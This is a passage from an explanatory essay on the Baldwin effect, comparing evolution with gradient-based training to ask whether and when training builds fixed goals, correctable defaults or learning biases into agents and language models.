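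Resendez Prado also reports some evidence of partial assimilation. With learning switched off, one evolved network still matched the reference moves 44% of the time, against 22.5% for the fixed engine on its own. However, the runs that never had any learning averaged 41.8%, so a network can get close to 44% without a learned behaviour to assimilate.

Resendez Prado does not claim a full demonstration of the Baldwin effect. The samples are small, and one standard test showed no significant difference in variance between the two sets of runs. The study is also about styles of play. All the networks in the main runs had the same fitness function, and Resendez Prado did not test whether any had acquired a different goal.

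### What different training signals charge for

Mayley distinguishes two ways of scoring a learner. Under continual assessment, the score builds up from birth, so time spent learning lowers it. Under posthumous assessment, only performance after learning counts, so learning doesn't lower the score unless the experimenter adds a penalty for it. Hinton and Nowlan scored their organisms after the learning trials, but their formula reduced the score for every trial, so Mayley classes the simulation as continual.

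Developers train language models with both kinds of signal, so the table extends Mayley's distinction to language models. This extension is an inference, because the studies behind it are about prediction and skills, and none tested whether a goal moved into the weights.

| Training signal | Cost of working out the goal again |
|---|---|
| Next-token loss | Worse predictions until the model has worked it out |
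| Reward for the final answer only | None, if the model still finishes in time and gets the answer right |
| Reward summed over an episode | The reward missed in the meantime |
| Length penalty | A deduction for the extra text, sometimes only above a threshold |

In the first stage of training, a language model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its next-token loss includes the error on every prediction. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes the total loss as the area under the curve of the model's error as it sees more of the data. A model that adapts slowly has a larger area under its curve. If a text is a sales pitch and the model takes 50 tokens to identify it as one, it will predict those 50 tokens worse than a model that predicted a sales pitch from the start.

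Continual assessment of this kind should favour building in whatever most texts have in common. But writers' aims vary, so the best starting point is a weighted guess about them. The content built into the model's weights is also an expectation about the text, and a model can expect a writer to have a goal without pursuing that goal itself.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, developers often reward a model only for its final answer, giving 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives the model no incentive to shorten its working. The signal is therefore close to posthumous assessment, since a model that spends 200 tokens establishing what the task requires gets the same reward as one that already knew.

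A method in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) deliberately removes the penalty for poor performance during learning. The agent makes some exploratory runs and sees the rewards it gets, but the algorithm counts those rewards as zero when it updates the weights. The agent can therefore do badly in these runs without penalty, provided that it learns something useful for the later ones.

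*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a language model that makes several attempts at a task and writes notes to itself in between. Each attempt is rewarded for its improvement over the previous one. In the sum of these improvements, the early scores cancel out and only the last remains. In practice, early scores still matter somewhat because Yang and colleagues give later improvements less weight, so succeeding at once earns more reward than succeeding later. Success on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, rose from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% within five attempts.

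**Reward summed over an episode.** Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, also train a model over several attempts, but they count the reward from every attempt. By default, a success on the second attempt earns 60% of the reward for a success on the first, and a success on the third earns 36%. The attempts stop once the model succeeds, so a model that uses its first attempt only to explore gives up at least 40% of the reward. Developers can reduce this loss by discounting later attempts less.

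Even so, the trained models kept exploring. In Minesweeper, they succeeded on the first attempt 44.1% of the time, against 52.0% for the best model from ordinary reinforcement learning, but within three attempts they succeeded 74.4% of the time, against 55.1%. Learning helped more than it hurt because each board was different, so the model could not have stored the solution in its weights.

Qu and colleagues propose a way to penalize a model for having to learn within a single answer. They divide the model's working into stretches and estimate, after each one, how likely the model would be to succeed if it had to answer immediately. Cumulative regret is the gap between this chance and the best achievable chance, added up over all the stretches. A model that hasn't yet learned its goal has a low chance of success, so its regret grows until it does. Their training method approximates this penalty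 with a bonus for each stretch that raises the chance of success. The bonus rewards progress, so on its own it gives no extra credit to a model that had the goal from the start.

Length penalties lower the reward for reasoning at length, which would otherwise go unpenalized. Yang and colleagues use a penalty that is zero up to half the maximum length and then rises linearly. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the maximum is 4,096 tokens and the full penalty is 1 point, while success earns 10 points and failure loses 10. A response of 3,072 tokens loses half a point. A model can therefore work out its goal without penalty if its whole response stays below 2,048 tokens.

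A stricter penalty would put more pressure on the model to skip this work. Qu and colleagues warn that training a model to succeed in as few tokens as possible can make it commit to an answer too early. The model might also commit to a goal too early, by assuming the usual one without checking the prompt.

### When a fixed target pays

The room with three coloured targets shows how much the training signal matters. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the agent scores one point for every step it spends at the right target. An agent with no built-in target needs 5 steps to find the right one, so it scores 95 points. An agent that always goes to red, and gets there immediately, scores 100 points if red is right and nothing if it isn't. If red is right in a fraction p of episodes, this agent averages 100p points, so it scores higher on average than the first agent only if red is right in more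 than 95% of episodes.

Now suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for being at the right target when the episode ends, and nothing for earlier steps. The agent that learns always gets 1, while the agent with the fixed target averages p. The fixed target never beats learning, and matches it only if red is right every time.

With a point for every step, the threshold depends on how much of the episode the search takes up. If the search takes k steps out of T, a fixed target pays when p is greater than 1 − k/T. With a search of 5 steps, this gives:

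| Length of episode | Points for the agent that learns | Red must be right in more than |
|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 2 | 29% of episodes |
| 10 steps | 5 | 50% |
| 100 steps | 95 | 95% |
| 1,000 steps | 995 | 99.5% |

In the 7-step case, if the three colours are right equally often, red is right in 33% of episodes, which is above the threshold. Surprisingly, the agent does better to go to red every time, although red is usually wrong, because looking for the right target leaves hardly any time to benefit from it. Turney writes that the drawbacks of learning favour instinct in stable environments, but in very short lifetimes they can favour a fixed response in variable ones too.

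In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) found this pattern in networks they trained by gradient descent. Their agents chose repeatedly between an option that always gave a reward of 0 and an uncertain option whose average reward changed from one lifetime to the next. The uncertain option was worse on average, but in some lifetimes it was better, and an agent could find out only by trying it. In both the mathematical solution and the trained networks, some agents explored and then chose, while others never tried the uncertain option.

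Not exploring was the best policy when the uncertain option was rarely better or its payoffs were too noisy for the agent to judge in time. Longer lifetimes made learning worthwhile over a wider range of conditions. Near the edge of that range, some of the 1,000 networks trained on the same task learned and others used a fixed response, so the outcome depended partly on chance.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to goals. Agents moved through a maze where a small reward was in the same place in every lifetime, while the places of the medium and large rewards changed. After reaching a reward, an agent returned to the start and could go again. Agents trained with short lifetimes always walked to the small reward. Those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one.

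Where an agent headed at the start of its life thus depended on how long its lifetimes had been in training. The agents also did worse when the test lifetime differed from the training lifetime. An agent that had learned to settle for the small reward still did so when it had plenty of time to find a better one. This is good evidence that gradient training can build in a destination when time spent learning lowers the summed reward, at least in small networks. As with the agent in the room, one could also say that these agents all pursue reward.

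The 95% threshold applies to a built-in target that replaces learning. The threshold is much lower for a default, which the agent can abandon if it is wrong. Suppose an agent goes to red first and, if red is wrong, loses 5 steps before starting the usual 5-step search. It earns 100 points when red is right and 90 when it is wrong, so it beats the agent with no built-in target if red is right more than half the time. It also beats the agent with the fixed target unless red is always right. So when training does build in a goal, the model may often still be able to override it.

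Learning can also fail, which reduces the agent's reward even when only the final result is rewarded. If the agent misreads the sign in one episode out of ten, it ends up at the right target 90% of the time. An agent that always goes to red will earn more reward if red is right in more than 90% of episodes. A model that must infer its goal from vague instructions may be in this position, since it gets no reward if it guesses wrong.

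If two agents always find the right target in time and only one has a default, a reward for the final result gives both the same score. Training then creates no pressure to add or remove the default. The two agents will look the same until they meet a blank sign, when the one with the default goes to red.

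## The view that selection builds in rewards and learning biases

On the third view, most inherited goals are like a taste for sweetness, which leads an animal to whatever fruit is ripe where it lives. If the most nourishing fruit differs from one generation to the next, being born with this taste helps the animal more than being born with a taste for one particular fruit. When circumstances vary, selection cannot build in a specific aim, because none is right in every lifetime, but it can build in whatever helps each individual learn the right one.

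On this view, selection builds in rewards, which determine what counts as good or bad for an individual, and learning biases, such as how the individual behaves at first and how quickly experience changes its behaviour. An inherited reward is a built-in goal, because the individual has it before any experience. An inherited learning rate isn't a goal, although it can affect which goals the individual learns.

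This view agrees with Baldwin that whatever stays the same for long enough can become inborn. It differs about what usually stays the same.

### Where a learner's standard of success comes from

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms could recognise the right network because the program signalled when they had found it. An animal gets no such signal because it cannot sense its own fitness. Nolfi and Floreano point out in their review *Learning and evolution* that the senses supply a huge amount of information, but that it shows only very indirectly how well an individual is doing or what it should change. They suggest that evolution may turn some of this information into reinforcement signals that the individual generates itself. For example, a burn hurts at once, while any effect on the number of offspring may take years to appear.

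Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, define the best inherited reward mathematically, adapting earlier work by Singh. In simplified notation, it is

R* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of behaviour that results when an agent learns from reward R, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and argmax picks the R that gives the highest average fitness. The best reward need not resemble fitness. A reward for sweetness could work better than a reward for having offspring, because an animal can learn from sweetness every day.

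The equation assumes that only one agent is learning. If the others learn too, their behaviour changes what it takes to be fit, and the best reward changes with it. Abrantes and colleagues conclude that the evolution of rewards has no clear fixed point to settle on, so an inherited reward can go out of date just as an inherited behaviour can. (Their own algorithm avoids the problem by giving agents a fixed reward that the researchers designed, so it doesn't show what rewards evolution would produce.)

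### Ackley and Littman's agents

David Ackley and Michael Littman published the best-known simulation of inherited rewards in the early 1990s. Mitchell describes it in detail in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*. The simulated agents move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Eating gives them energy, and they die if they run out of it or a predator catches them.

Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network rates the agent's current situation with a single number, and its weights come from the genes and never change during life. The action network determines which way the agent moves, and its weights are also inherited but change through learning.

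At every step, the agent rates its situation and subtracts the previous step's rating from the new one. If the result is positive, the learning rule makes the agent's last move more likely in similar situations, and if it is negative, less likely. The agent then chooses its next move with the adjusted action network. An agent will learn to approach food if its evaluation network gives high ratings near food, but it would also learn to approach predators if the network gave high ratings near them.

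Offspring inherit their parents' genes, with occasional mutations, but nothing their parents learned. Agents with enough energy reproduce, so good genes spread because their carriers survive and have more offspring. Ackley and Littman did not write a formula for fitness.

Mitchell describes the evaluation network as holding the agent's innate goals and desires. This makes the simulation more relevant to goals than experiments on strings of bits, although the goals are very simple.

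Ackley and Littman measured how long populations survived, running each condition 100 times for up to a million steps. Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longest, and those that could only learn did almost as well. Populations that could only evolve did hardly better than those with fixed random weights, and both did considerably worse than populations whose agents moved at random. About 60% of the populations that could only evolve had died out by step 1,500.

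Ackley and Littman explained these results by saying that "it is easier to generate a good evaluation function than a good action function". In the populations that could only learn, some agents probably started with a good evaluation network by luck and could then learn how to act on it. If this is right, a random search will find a useful goal more easily than the behaviour needed to achieve it, which is a reason to expect goals to become built in first. But this explanation was a guess they made after seeing the results.

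### The 2026 reimplementation

The original paper left out details such as the learning rates and reported no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation, published their code and ran 4,000 trials for each condition. They stopped every trial at 2,000 steps.

| Agents | Mean survival of the population | Trials still running at step 2,000 |
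|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 steps | 479 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 92 |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 steps, so chance is unlikely to explain the ranking. The ranking confirms that learning helps more than evolution over this period, and that combining the two is slightly better than learning alone. It differs from the original in that fixed networks did better than random movement.

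Adding evolution to learning gave an advantage of only 60 steps, or about 6%. The true advantage may be larger, because 12% of the populations with both were still alive when their trials ended. Evolution also had little time to work, so its poor result on its own is weak evidence about what it could achieve over millions of steps.

The reimplementation gives some support to Ackley and Littman's guess that good goals are easier to find than good behaviour. Each network receives 28 inputs. The evaluation network has one output and the action network has two, so the goal takes 28 weights and the behaviour takes 56, which add up to the 84 weights that Mitchell reports for the original genome. Counting weights is only a rough measure of difficulty, because some weights matter more than others.

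Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both networks with short lists of adjustable rules. Rule-based agents that could learn but did not evolve lasted 1,149 steps on average, longer than neural agents with both learning and evolution. With evolution as well, they averaged 1,277 steps. The form in which an agent stores its behaviour is also a learning bias, and here it made more difference than evolution did. The researchers chose this form themselves, so the result shows that such biases are valuable but not that selection would find them.

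### What happened to the inherited goals

Ackley and Littman kept one successful population going far beyond the usual limit. Mitchell says it lasted almost 9 million generations, but probably meant time steps, the unit used for the rest of the experiment.

To find out which genes mattered at different times, they measured how quickly different parts of the genome changed. Mutation affects every gene equally, so if a gene hardly changes, agents with mutations in it must be leaving fewer descendants, which means the gene is important for survival. They compared genes for evaluating food, genes for acting towards food, and genes with no function that they had added to the genome.

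As expected, the genes without a function changed fastest. For the first 600,000 steps, the evaluation genes changed least. After that, the action genes changed least and the evaluation genes became more variable.

Ackley and Littman saw this as a version of the Baldwin effect. At first, agents had to learn to approach food, and they could do so only if their evaluation network rated being near food as good. Later, agents were born with a tendency to approach food, so they depended less on learning and on the goal that guided it. Newborn agents no longer had to learn to feed themselves, which helps to explain why the population lasted so long.

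The result only partly supports the third view. Selection first preserved an inherited goal, while agents were still learning the behaviour. But food was good for agents in every generation, and in this stable situation the behaviour itself eventually became inborn. The goal then lost much of its importance, as Hinton and Nowlan's footnote about ancestral goals would suggest. An inherited reward stays important only if each generation still has to learn something from it.

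Ackley and Littman used another effect, which they named "shielding", to help explain why the population eventually died out. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo define shielding as well-adapted inborn behaviour protecting a badly adapted learning system from selection. For example, an agent may be born with good feeding behaviour but an evaluation network that rates food as bad. It may eat well enough to reproduce before learning does much harm, so selection does little to remove the faulty evaluation. If learning later has more influence, or the inborn behaviour is no longer enough, the agent will learn to avoid food.

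This is the hiding effect in reverse, because good inborn behaviour makes up for poor goals.

The measurements show that selection on the food evaluations weakened, but because they are only rates of change, they cannot show whether agents came to rate food as bad. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, also cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the population's shift from learned to inborn behaviour or measured how strong the effect was. The 2026 reimplementation ran for 2,000 steps, far too few for either the Baldwin effect or shielding to appear as it did in the original, so the account of the lost goals still depends on a single population.

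### Rewards that come apart from fitness

Later simulations use the same division between inherited rewards and learned behaviour. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), each agent inherits a set of weights that turn its food intake, actions and sensor readings into a reward. It then learns how to move by proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method. Agents do not inherit their parents' learned behaviour, so each newborn has to learn to move from its inherited rewards.

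An inherited reward is a proxy for fitness, so a learner can find ways to get the reward without improving its fitness. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) gave simulated agents a reward based only on energy. The agents learned to stop mating, presumably because mating brought them no energy. Learning therefore worked against evolution, since an agent that doesn't mate leaves no offspring, however well it forages.

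The researchers solved this by adding a reward for mating, which they compared to pleasure. With both rewards, learning kept alive populations that died out under evolution alone. Learning also protected badly adapted agents from selection, another example of the hiding effect. The experiment shows why selection would favour a mating reward, since agents without one would leave few or no offspring. It doesn't show that such a reward would evolve, because the researchers designed both rewards themselves.

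Even a reward that includes reproduction can be a poor guide. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) describes agents that reproduce by dividing, and uses the reward

r = change in energy + 0.2 for a birth − 0.5 for death from lack of energy

The change in energy after a division includes the energy of both parent and child. An agent can therefore learn to divide because each division brings a reward, even if repeated division harms the population, for instance by producing so many agents that they exhaust the food supply.

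Ackley ran into a similar conflict between individuals and populations. According to Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, Ackley edited the genes of some successful agents so that they could use resources they had been ignoring. The edited agents did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller than those that had evolved naturally. Ackley thought these populations would not last more than 300 generations. His edit was not specifically to the reward, but it shows how hard it can be for a designer to foresee what will work in the long run.

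Rewards can also change much faster if parents pass on what they have learned about them. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024), parents adjust the size of each reward based on their own experience, and their offspring inherit the adjusted values. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarded at first but turned out to be harmful, and it learned to respond appropriately to new objects. This is Lamarckian inheritance, so it isn't evidence for the Baldwin effect, but it suggests one way for goals to keep up with an environment that changes too quickly for selection.

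### Inheriting a good place to start

The third view also holds that selection builds in learning biases. Fernando and colleagues tested this with networks that had to fit a different sine wave in each lifetime. The waves varied in height and in phase, which is how far along its cycle a wave starts. In each lifetime, a network took five steps of gradient descent on ten points from its wave and then had to predict ten other points.

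The best a network that cannot learn can do on this task is predict the average of all the waves. With learning, evolution could instead select starting weights that were easy to adjust to any of the waves. After 20,000 generations in one version of the experiment, the network's output had the shape of a sine wave before the network had received any data.

This starting curve alone doesn't show that evolution found more than the best single guess, because the average of the waves is itself a sine wave, with a height of about 1.6 (the mean height of 2.55 multiplied by 2/π). But the evolved networks also adapted faster than a network trained on sine waves in the ordinary way, so they must have inherited something besides the shape of the curve that helped them learn.

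The simulated cheetah described earlier faced a harder version of the problem, because running forwards and running backwards need very different behaviour. Each network went through ten episodes of 30 simulated seconds, with the rewarded direction alternating from one episode to the next. It updated its weights 75 times per episode. Its fitness was the total reward from all ten episodes, so any time spent running the wrong way lowered it.

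Fernando and colleagues compared Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance on this task. The Baldwinian networks started each episode with their inherited weights, while the Lamarckian networks kept their learned weights between episodes and then passed them on to their offspring.

The Baldwinian networks could learn to run in either direction within an episode, and they evolved high learning rates of about 0.005 to 0.01. The Lamarckian networks always ran backwards and did worse than networks that evolved without learning. Their learning rates fell to about 0.00001, the lowest values in the experiment.

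In this task, evolution preserved the ability to learn rather than replacing it with a fixed direction. No fixed direction could have scored well, because each was wrong half the time. The networks inherited their starting weights, their learning rate, and a set of 12 movements that they could combine, and they learned from the reward which way to run. The reward came from the environment and did not evolve, so the experiment is evidence about learning biases rather than inherited goals.

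In another task, the cheetah had to run at a target speed. This time the Lamarckian networks did better than the Baldwinian ones, and networks that could not learn did worst. The target speed rose by 0.2 from one episode to the next, so the weights the Lamarckian networks had adjusted to the last speed were nearly right for the new one. The Baldwinian networks had to start again from their inherited weights each time.

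Fernando and colleagues conclude that Baldwinian inheritance is better when tasks are varied or change quickly, and Lamarckian inheritance is better when they are similar. A separate experiment by Ackley and Littman, with about a million individuals all working on the same problem, fits this pattern. *Out of Control* reports that the Lamarckian version found solutions almost twice as good as the Darwinian one.

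The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The direction task results come from five runs: two Baldwinian, two Lamarckian and one without learning. In the speed task, the Lamarckian networks benefited from the order of the episodes as well as the similarity of the tasks, and might have done worse if the speeds had come in random order.

Frank notes that some gradient-based methods also throw away the weight changes made on each task, but they improve a single set of starting weights instead of a population.

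### Learning a task that evolution never included

If selection builds in ways of learning, these should also help with tasks that no ancestor faced. Thomas Miconi tested this in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*. In each task, a network saw two signals in a row, each a 0 or a 1, and had to give one of two responses based on them. There are 16 such tasks. Miconi set one aside as a test, in which the network had to judge whether the two signals were the same. He also left out the opposite task, judging whether they were different, because a network could otherwise have passed the test by reversing its answers to that task.

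The networks evolved on the other 14 tasks. Each network's lifetime was 400 trials on one of these tasks, chosen at random. It inherited its initial weights and a plasticity value for each connection, which set how much learning could change that connection. It had to learn the task from a signal showing how wrong its answers were.

At the start of evolution, the networks learned very little in their lifetimes. After 1,000 generations, they could learn the test task, although no earlier network had faced it. Since they could not have inherited the answer, they must have inherited a better way of learning. Fitness depended only on the last 100 trials, so mistakes earlier in life did not lower it. By Mayley's argument, selection would therefore have only weakly favoured networks born knowing any particular task.

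*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a 2026 preprint by Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez in eLife, reports that untrained networks did not get better at their task over the generations, even though the task stayed the same. The networks had to learn which attributes belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly. Each network trained for 100 rounds before the program scored it, and only its untrained weights passed to its offspring.

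After 4,000 generations, untrained networks were no better at the task than those at the beginning, and possibly worse. But they could learn it in 148 rounds, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

Midler and Vazquez found a similar gap in a pole-balancing task. Evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 steps out of 1,000, no better than untrained ones. However, their choices between left and right agreed with those of fully trained networks more often than chance would predict, so they had inherited part of a strategy that was useless until learning completed it.

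These results fit poorly with the first view, that a stable task should become inborn. One possible reason is that the networks were scored only after training, so performing well at birth gave no direct advantage. Selection may also have stopped too early for the next stage to appear. In its assessment, the journal called the evidence incomplete and said it was unclear how much these models differ from earlier ones. The networks learned skills and associations, so extending the results to goals is an inference.

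If goals did behave this way, a model might show no consistent aim when its prompt gives no information, yet have weights that make it adopt some goals much more quickly than others. The silence test would miss this difference, so one would have to measure how much instruction or feedback the model needs before it adopts each goal.

### A default that context can override

The third view allows built-in aims as specific as going to red. A specific aim can be a useful starting point even in a varied environment, if the agent can abandon it. In the room with three targets, how often the aim has to be right to be useful depends on how long the agent takes to change course when the aim is wrong.

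As before, an agent with no default spends 5 of its 100 steps finding the right target and scores 95. Suppose that an agent with a default reaches red immediately. If red is wrong, it needs d steps in total to notice the mistake and reach the right target. If red is right in a fraction p of episodes, its average score is

100p + (100 − d)(1 − p) = 100 − d(1 − p)

When red is right in 60% of episodes and correcting the default takes 5 steps, the agent scores 98, which is higher than it would score with no default. If correcting the default takes 15 steps, the agent scores 94, which is slightly lower than it would score with no default. More generally, the default raises the score when p > 1 − 5/d, where p is the fraction of episodes in which red is right and d is the number of steps it takes to correct the default.

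| Steps to correct the default | Average score if red is right in 60% of episodes | Red must be right in more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 | 0% |
| 10 | 96 | 50% |
| 15 | 94 | 67% |
| 50 | 80 | 90% |
| Never corrected | 60 | 95% |

The top row describes an agent that can correct a wrong default as quickly as an agent with no default can find the target. Its default is worth having if red is ever right. If the three colours are right equally often, it averages 96.7 points, compared with 95 for an agent with no default. So variation in the right goal does not by itself stop training from building in a default, but it makes a default that is slow to correct much less worth having.

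The formula also shows when there is pressure to keep a default easy to correct. Cutting the correction time from 15 steps to 5 adds 10(1 − p) points to the average score. That is 4 points if red is right in 60% of episodes, but only 0.1 if it is right in 99%, and nothing if it is always right. In a very stable environment, an agent could lose the ability to correct its default and still lose no reward, much as Ackley and Littman's agents could have poor goals while their inborn behaviour was good.

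For trained models, the third view therefore predicts that varied training will produce defaults that the prompt can easily override, along with general standards for working out what to aim for. Training in which one goal is nearly always right puts less pressure on a model to stay correctable. This prediction extends results from small evolved agents, and in most of those experiments the researchers supplied the reward from outside. A language model has no separate evaluation network to inspect for goals, so the prediction has to be tested through behaviour. An agent from either kind of training might go to red when the sign is blank. If the sign then shows blue, the agents would differ in how long they take to turn round, or in whether they turn round at all.

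## The view that gradient training is too unlike evolution

The views described so far all assume that training resembles evolution closely enough for us to learn something about weights from results about genes. Critics of the comparison point out that natural selection has little information to work with. An animal has thousands of genes, but selection acts only on the number of offspring the whole animal leaves. A good gene in an animal that dies young disappears along with the bad ones, and a useless gene can spread because it sits beside a very good one, as Harvey's persistent question marks did.

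Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, which measures the model's errors. It then adjusts all the weights at once, each in the direction that lowers the loss. It can do this for a billion weights from one batch of examples, without needing a population or waiting for a helpful mutation.

Reinforcement learning is in between. If developers reward only the final answer, the model gets one score for the whole episode, much as an animal does. The algorithm then makes every action in a successful episode more likely, including actions that contributed nothing. But it still calculates a separate adjustment for each weight, which selection cannot do.

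### Pope's argument

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope objects to a different part of the comparison. Pope mainly argues against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly outrun the methods for keeping AI safe, but applies the same reasoning to inner alignment.

Pope conservatively estimates that a human brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution then changes the gene pool slightly, and death erases what the brain learned, except for the fraction that culture passes on. Nobody trains AI systems by running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and slightly adjusting the starting point.

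In Pope's account, evolution never worked on human values directly. It shaped the brain's learning process and the signals that drive it, such as rewards and errors in prediction, and each person's values develop from these signals and from experience. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. When modern people use contraception, this doesn't show a trained system going wrong in a new environment, because nobody alive today was trained in the old one. Gradient descent acts on the weights that produce a model's behaviour, so it has more in common with learning in a brain. (Pope doesn't find that comparison very informative either, only better than the one with evolution.)

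If this is right, a whole training run corresponds to a lifetime, and the Baldwin effect could act only between runs. Within a run, Pope expects that training a model to take an action in some circumstances makes it more likely to take similar actions in similar circumstances. This rule is plausible. In the room with three targets, though, if red is right in every training episode and the sign always shows red, each rewarded episode is an example of both going to red and following the sign. The rule therefore doesn't determine which the agent will do when the sign shows blue.

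Researchers also disagree about how much evolution leaves to learning, which matters here because genes resemble a model's weights more closely when they specify more behaviour. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), agrees that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but notes that Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning a smaller role. Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, also saw growing evidence that the human brain contains more instinct than people usually acknowledge.

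Pope's billion-to-one ratio matters less for the Baldwin effect than for sudden jumps in ability. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had at most 1,000 learning trials, and Fernando and colleagues' sine-wave networks took only five steps. The effect requires that a system lose what it learned at the end of each lifetime and score better if it starts closer to the answer. In-context learning can meet both conditions, whether or not the outer loop is called evolution.

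Pope also cites model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which uses gradient descent to find starting weights that can be quickly adapted to new tasks. The original method used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop than in the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance with little or no inner loop. Pope concludes that large inner loops aren't worth the extra computation. But the result also looks rather like assimilation, because good starting weights had made most of the inner learning unnecessary. The results concern skills, so they are at most indirect evidence about goals.

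### Training as selective breeding

Some people who reject natural selection as a model for training prefer selective breeding. Dog breeders choose the conditions their dogs live in and which behaviour lets a dog reproduce, much as developers choose a model's training texts, tasks and rewards. On this comparison, a model should be judged by whether it behaves as its developers intended, including in situations they didn't train it on. Whether it wants a low loss is irrelevant, just as it is irrelevant whether a sheepdog wants as many puppies as possible.

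Comparing training to selective breeding better describes who sets the target. It doesn't answer the objection about information, because a breeder must also wait for a promising puppy to be born and then accept all of its traits.

It also doesn't make the Baldwin effect less relevant. Some of the best laboratory evidence for genetic assimilation comes from selective breeding, in the fly experiments of Waddington and of Sabarís and colleagues. Breeders can also run into the hiding effect. If they choose sheepdogs after a year of training, they may not know which dogs have a strong instinct and which had a good teacher. They could see the difference by testing untrained puppies.

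### Evolution as noisy gradient ascent

Although selection gets only one result from each animal, a population provides many results at once. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, shows mathematically that these can add up to a gradient. The derivation assumes organisms that reproduce without sex and whose genotype φ is a list of continuous numbers. In each generation, selection changes the share of each genotype in proportion to its fitness F(φ). Mutation then adds a small random change that is equally likely to go in any direction. For a group of similar organisms with average genotype φ and variance σ², the result is approximately

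next φ = φ + σ² ∇log F(φ)

next σ² = σ² + μ²

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, here the direction in which the logarithm of fitness rises fastest, and μ² is the variance that mutation adds. The first equation is gradient ascent with genetic variation as the step size. Organisms with slightly different genes leave different numbers of offspring, and the average of these differences gives the slope without any organism calculating it.

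For example, a single organism has no variance, so selection cannot move the average at first. Mutation gives its offspring a variance of μ², and the next generation has 2μ², so the same slope moves the average twice as far.

The approximation fails if the group becomes too spread out. Grimmer therefore follows a random part of the group with a smaller variance. This part's average usually differs a little from the whole group's, which adds random noise to the first equation. This noise is genetic drift, and its variance equals the reduction in the group's variance.

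An even simpler derivation uses one parent and one mutant at a time. Suppose a mutation δ replaces its parent with probability ½ + kδ·∇f, where f is fitness and k measures the strength of selection. Every mutation is as likely to arise as its opposite, but the one that raises fitness is more likely to replace the parent. If mutations have variance μ² in each direction, the average step is kμ²∇f, which points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

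This version requires a fixed fitness function, a fixed-length genome of continuous numbers, and extremely small mutations with no preferred direction. It also rules out gene exchange, although a similar result holds for larger populations if their genes eventually mix completely. Grimmer's derivation allows the environment to change between generations, but requires asexual reproduction and a log fitness that is close to quadratic across the group. In both, an organism's fitness cannot depend on what the others do.

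Real animals violate several of these assumptions. Most reproduce sexually, their genes come in discrete variants, and a good feeding place is worth less when others have found it. Hinton and Nowlan's needle-in-a-haystack problem also violates the assumption of a smooth slope, because without learning, getting closer to the solution doesn't improve fitness.

The noise also differs. In gradient descent, it comes from training on a small batch of examples at a time, so weights that matter for the same examples tend to move together, whereas mutation changes each weight independently. Grimmer finds that ordinary stochastic gradient descent becomes a faithful simulation of evolution if the right kind of noise is added. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, also needs a change to its momentum. Frank's general equation covers all these algorithms, but Grimmer regards it as a classification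 that cannot show whether evolution could carry them out.

These derivations weaken the objection about information, at least for small changes in large populations. They don't resolve Pope's objection, because they don't specify what φ represents. Following the gradient improves rewards and learning rules if φ represents genes that encode them, but it improves behaviour if φ represents weights that encode behaviour more directly.

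### What a model inherits from an episode

Training might also differ from evolution in what it keeps from each episode. Turney points out that Lamarckian inheritance needs a way to work backwards from an acquired trait to genes that would produce it. If an animal stretched its neck to reach leaves, some mechanism would have to find a genetic change that produces a longer neck and make that change in the animal's DNA. The Baldwin effect doesn't need this step, because selection only favours some animals over others.

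Turney expects working backwards to be impractical for most difficult problems, even on a computer. In one of Turney's projects, genes set the biases of a program that learned decision trees, which classify things through a series of questions. The program could easily produce a tree from biases and data, but nobody knew how to recover the biases from the tree.

If both loops change the same weights, what is learned within a lifetime is easy to pass on. Fernando and colleagues could create Lamarckian inheritance by copying the learned weights. In-context learning is harder to pass on because it exists only in the model's temporary activity, but gradient descent can partly transfer it into the weights. Suppose an agent reads on a sign that blue is right, goes to blue and gets a reward. The training algorithm can calculate which weight changes would make those actions more likely next time,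 which evolution cannot do.

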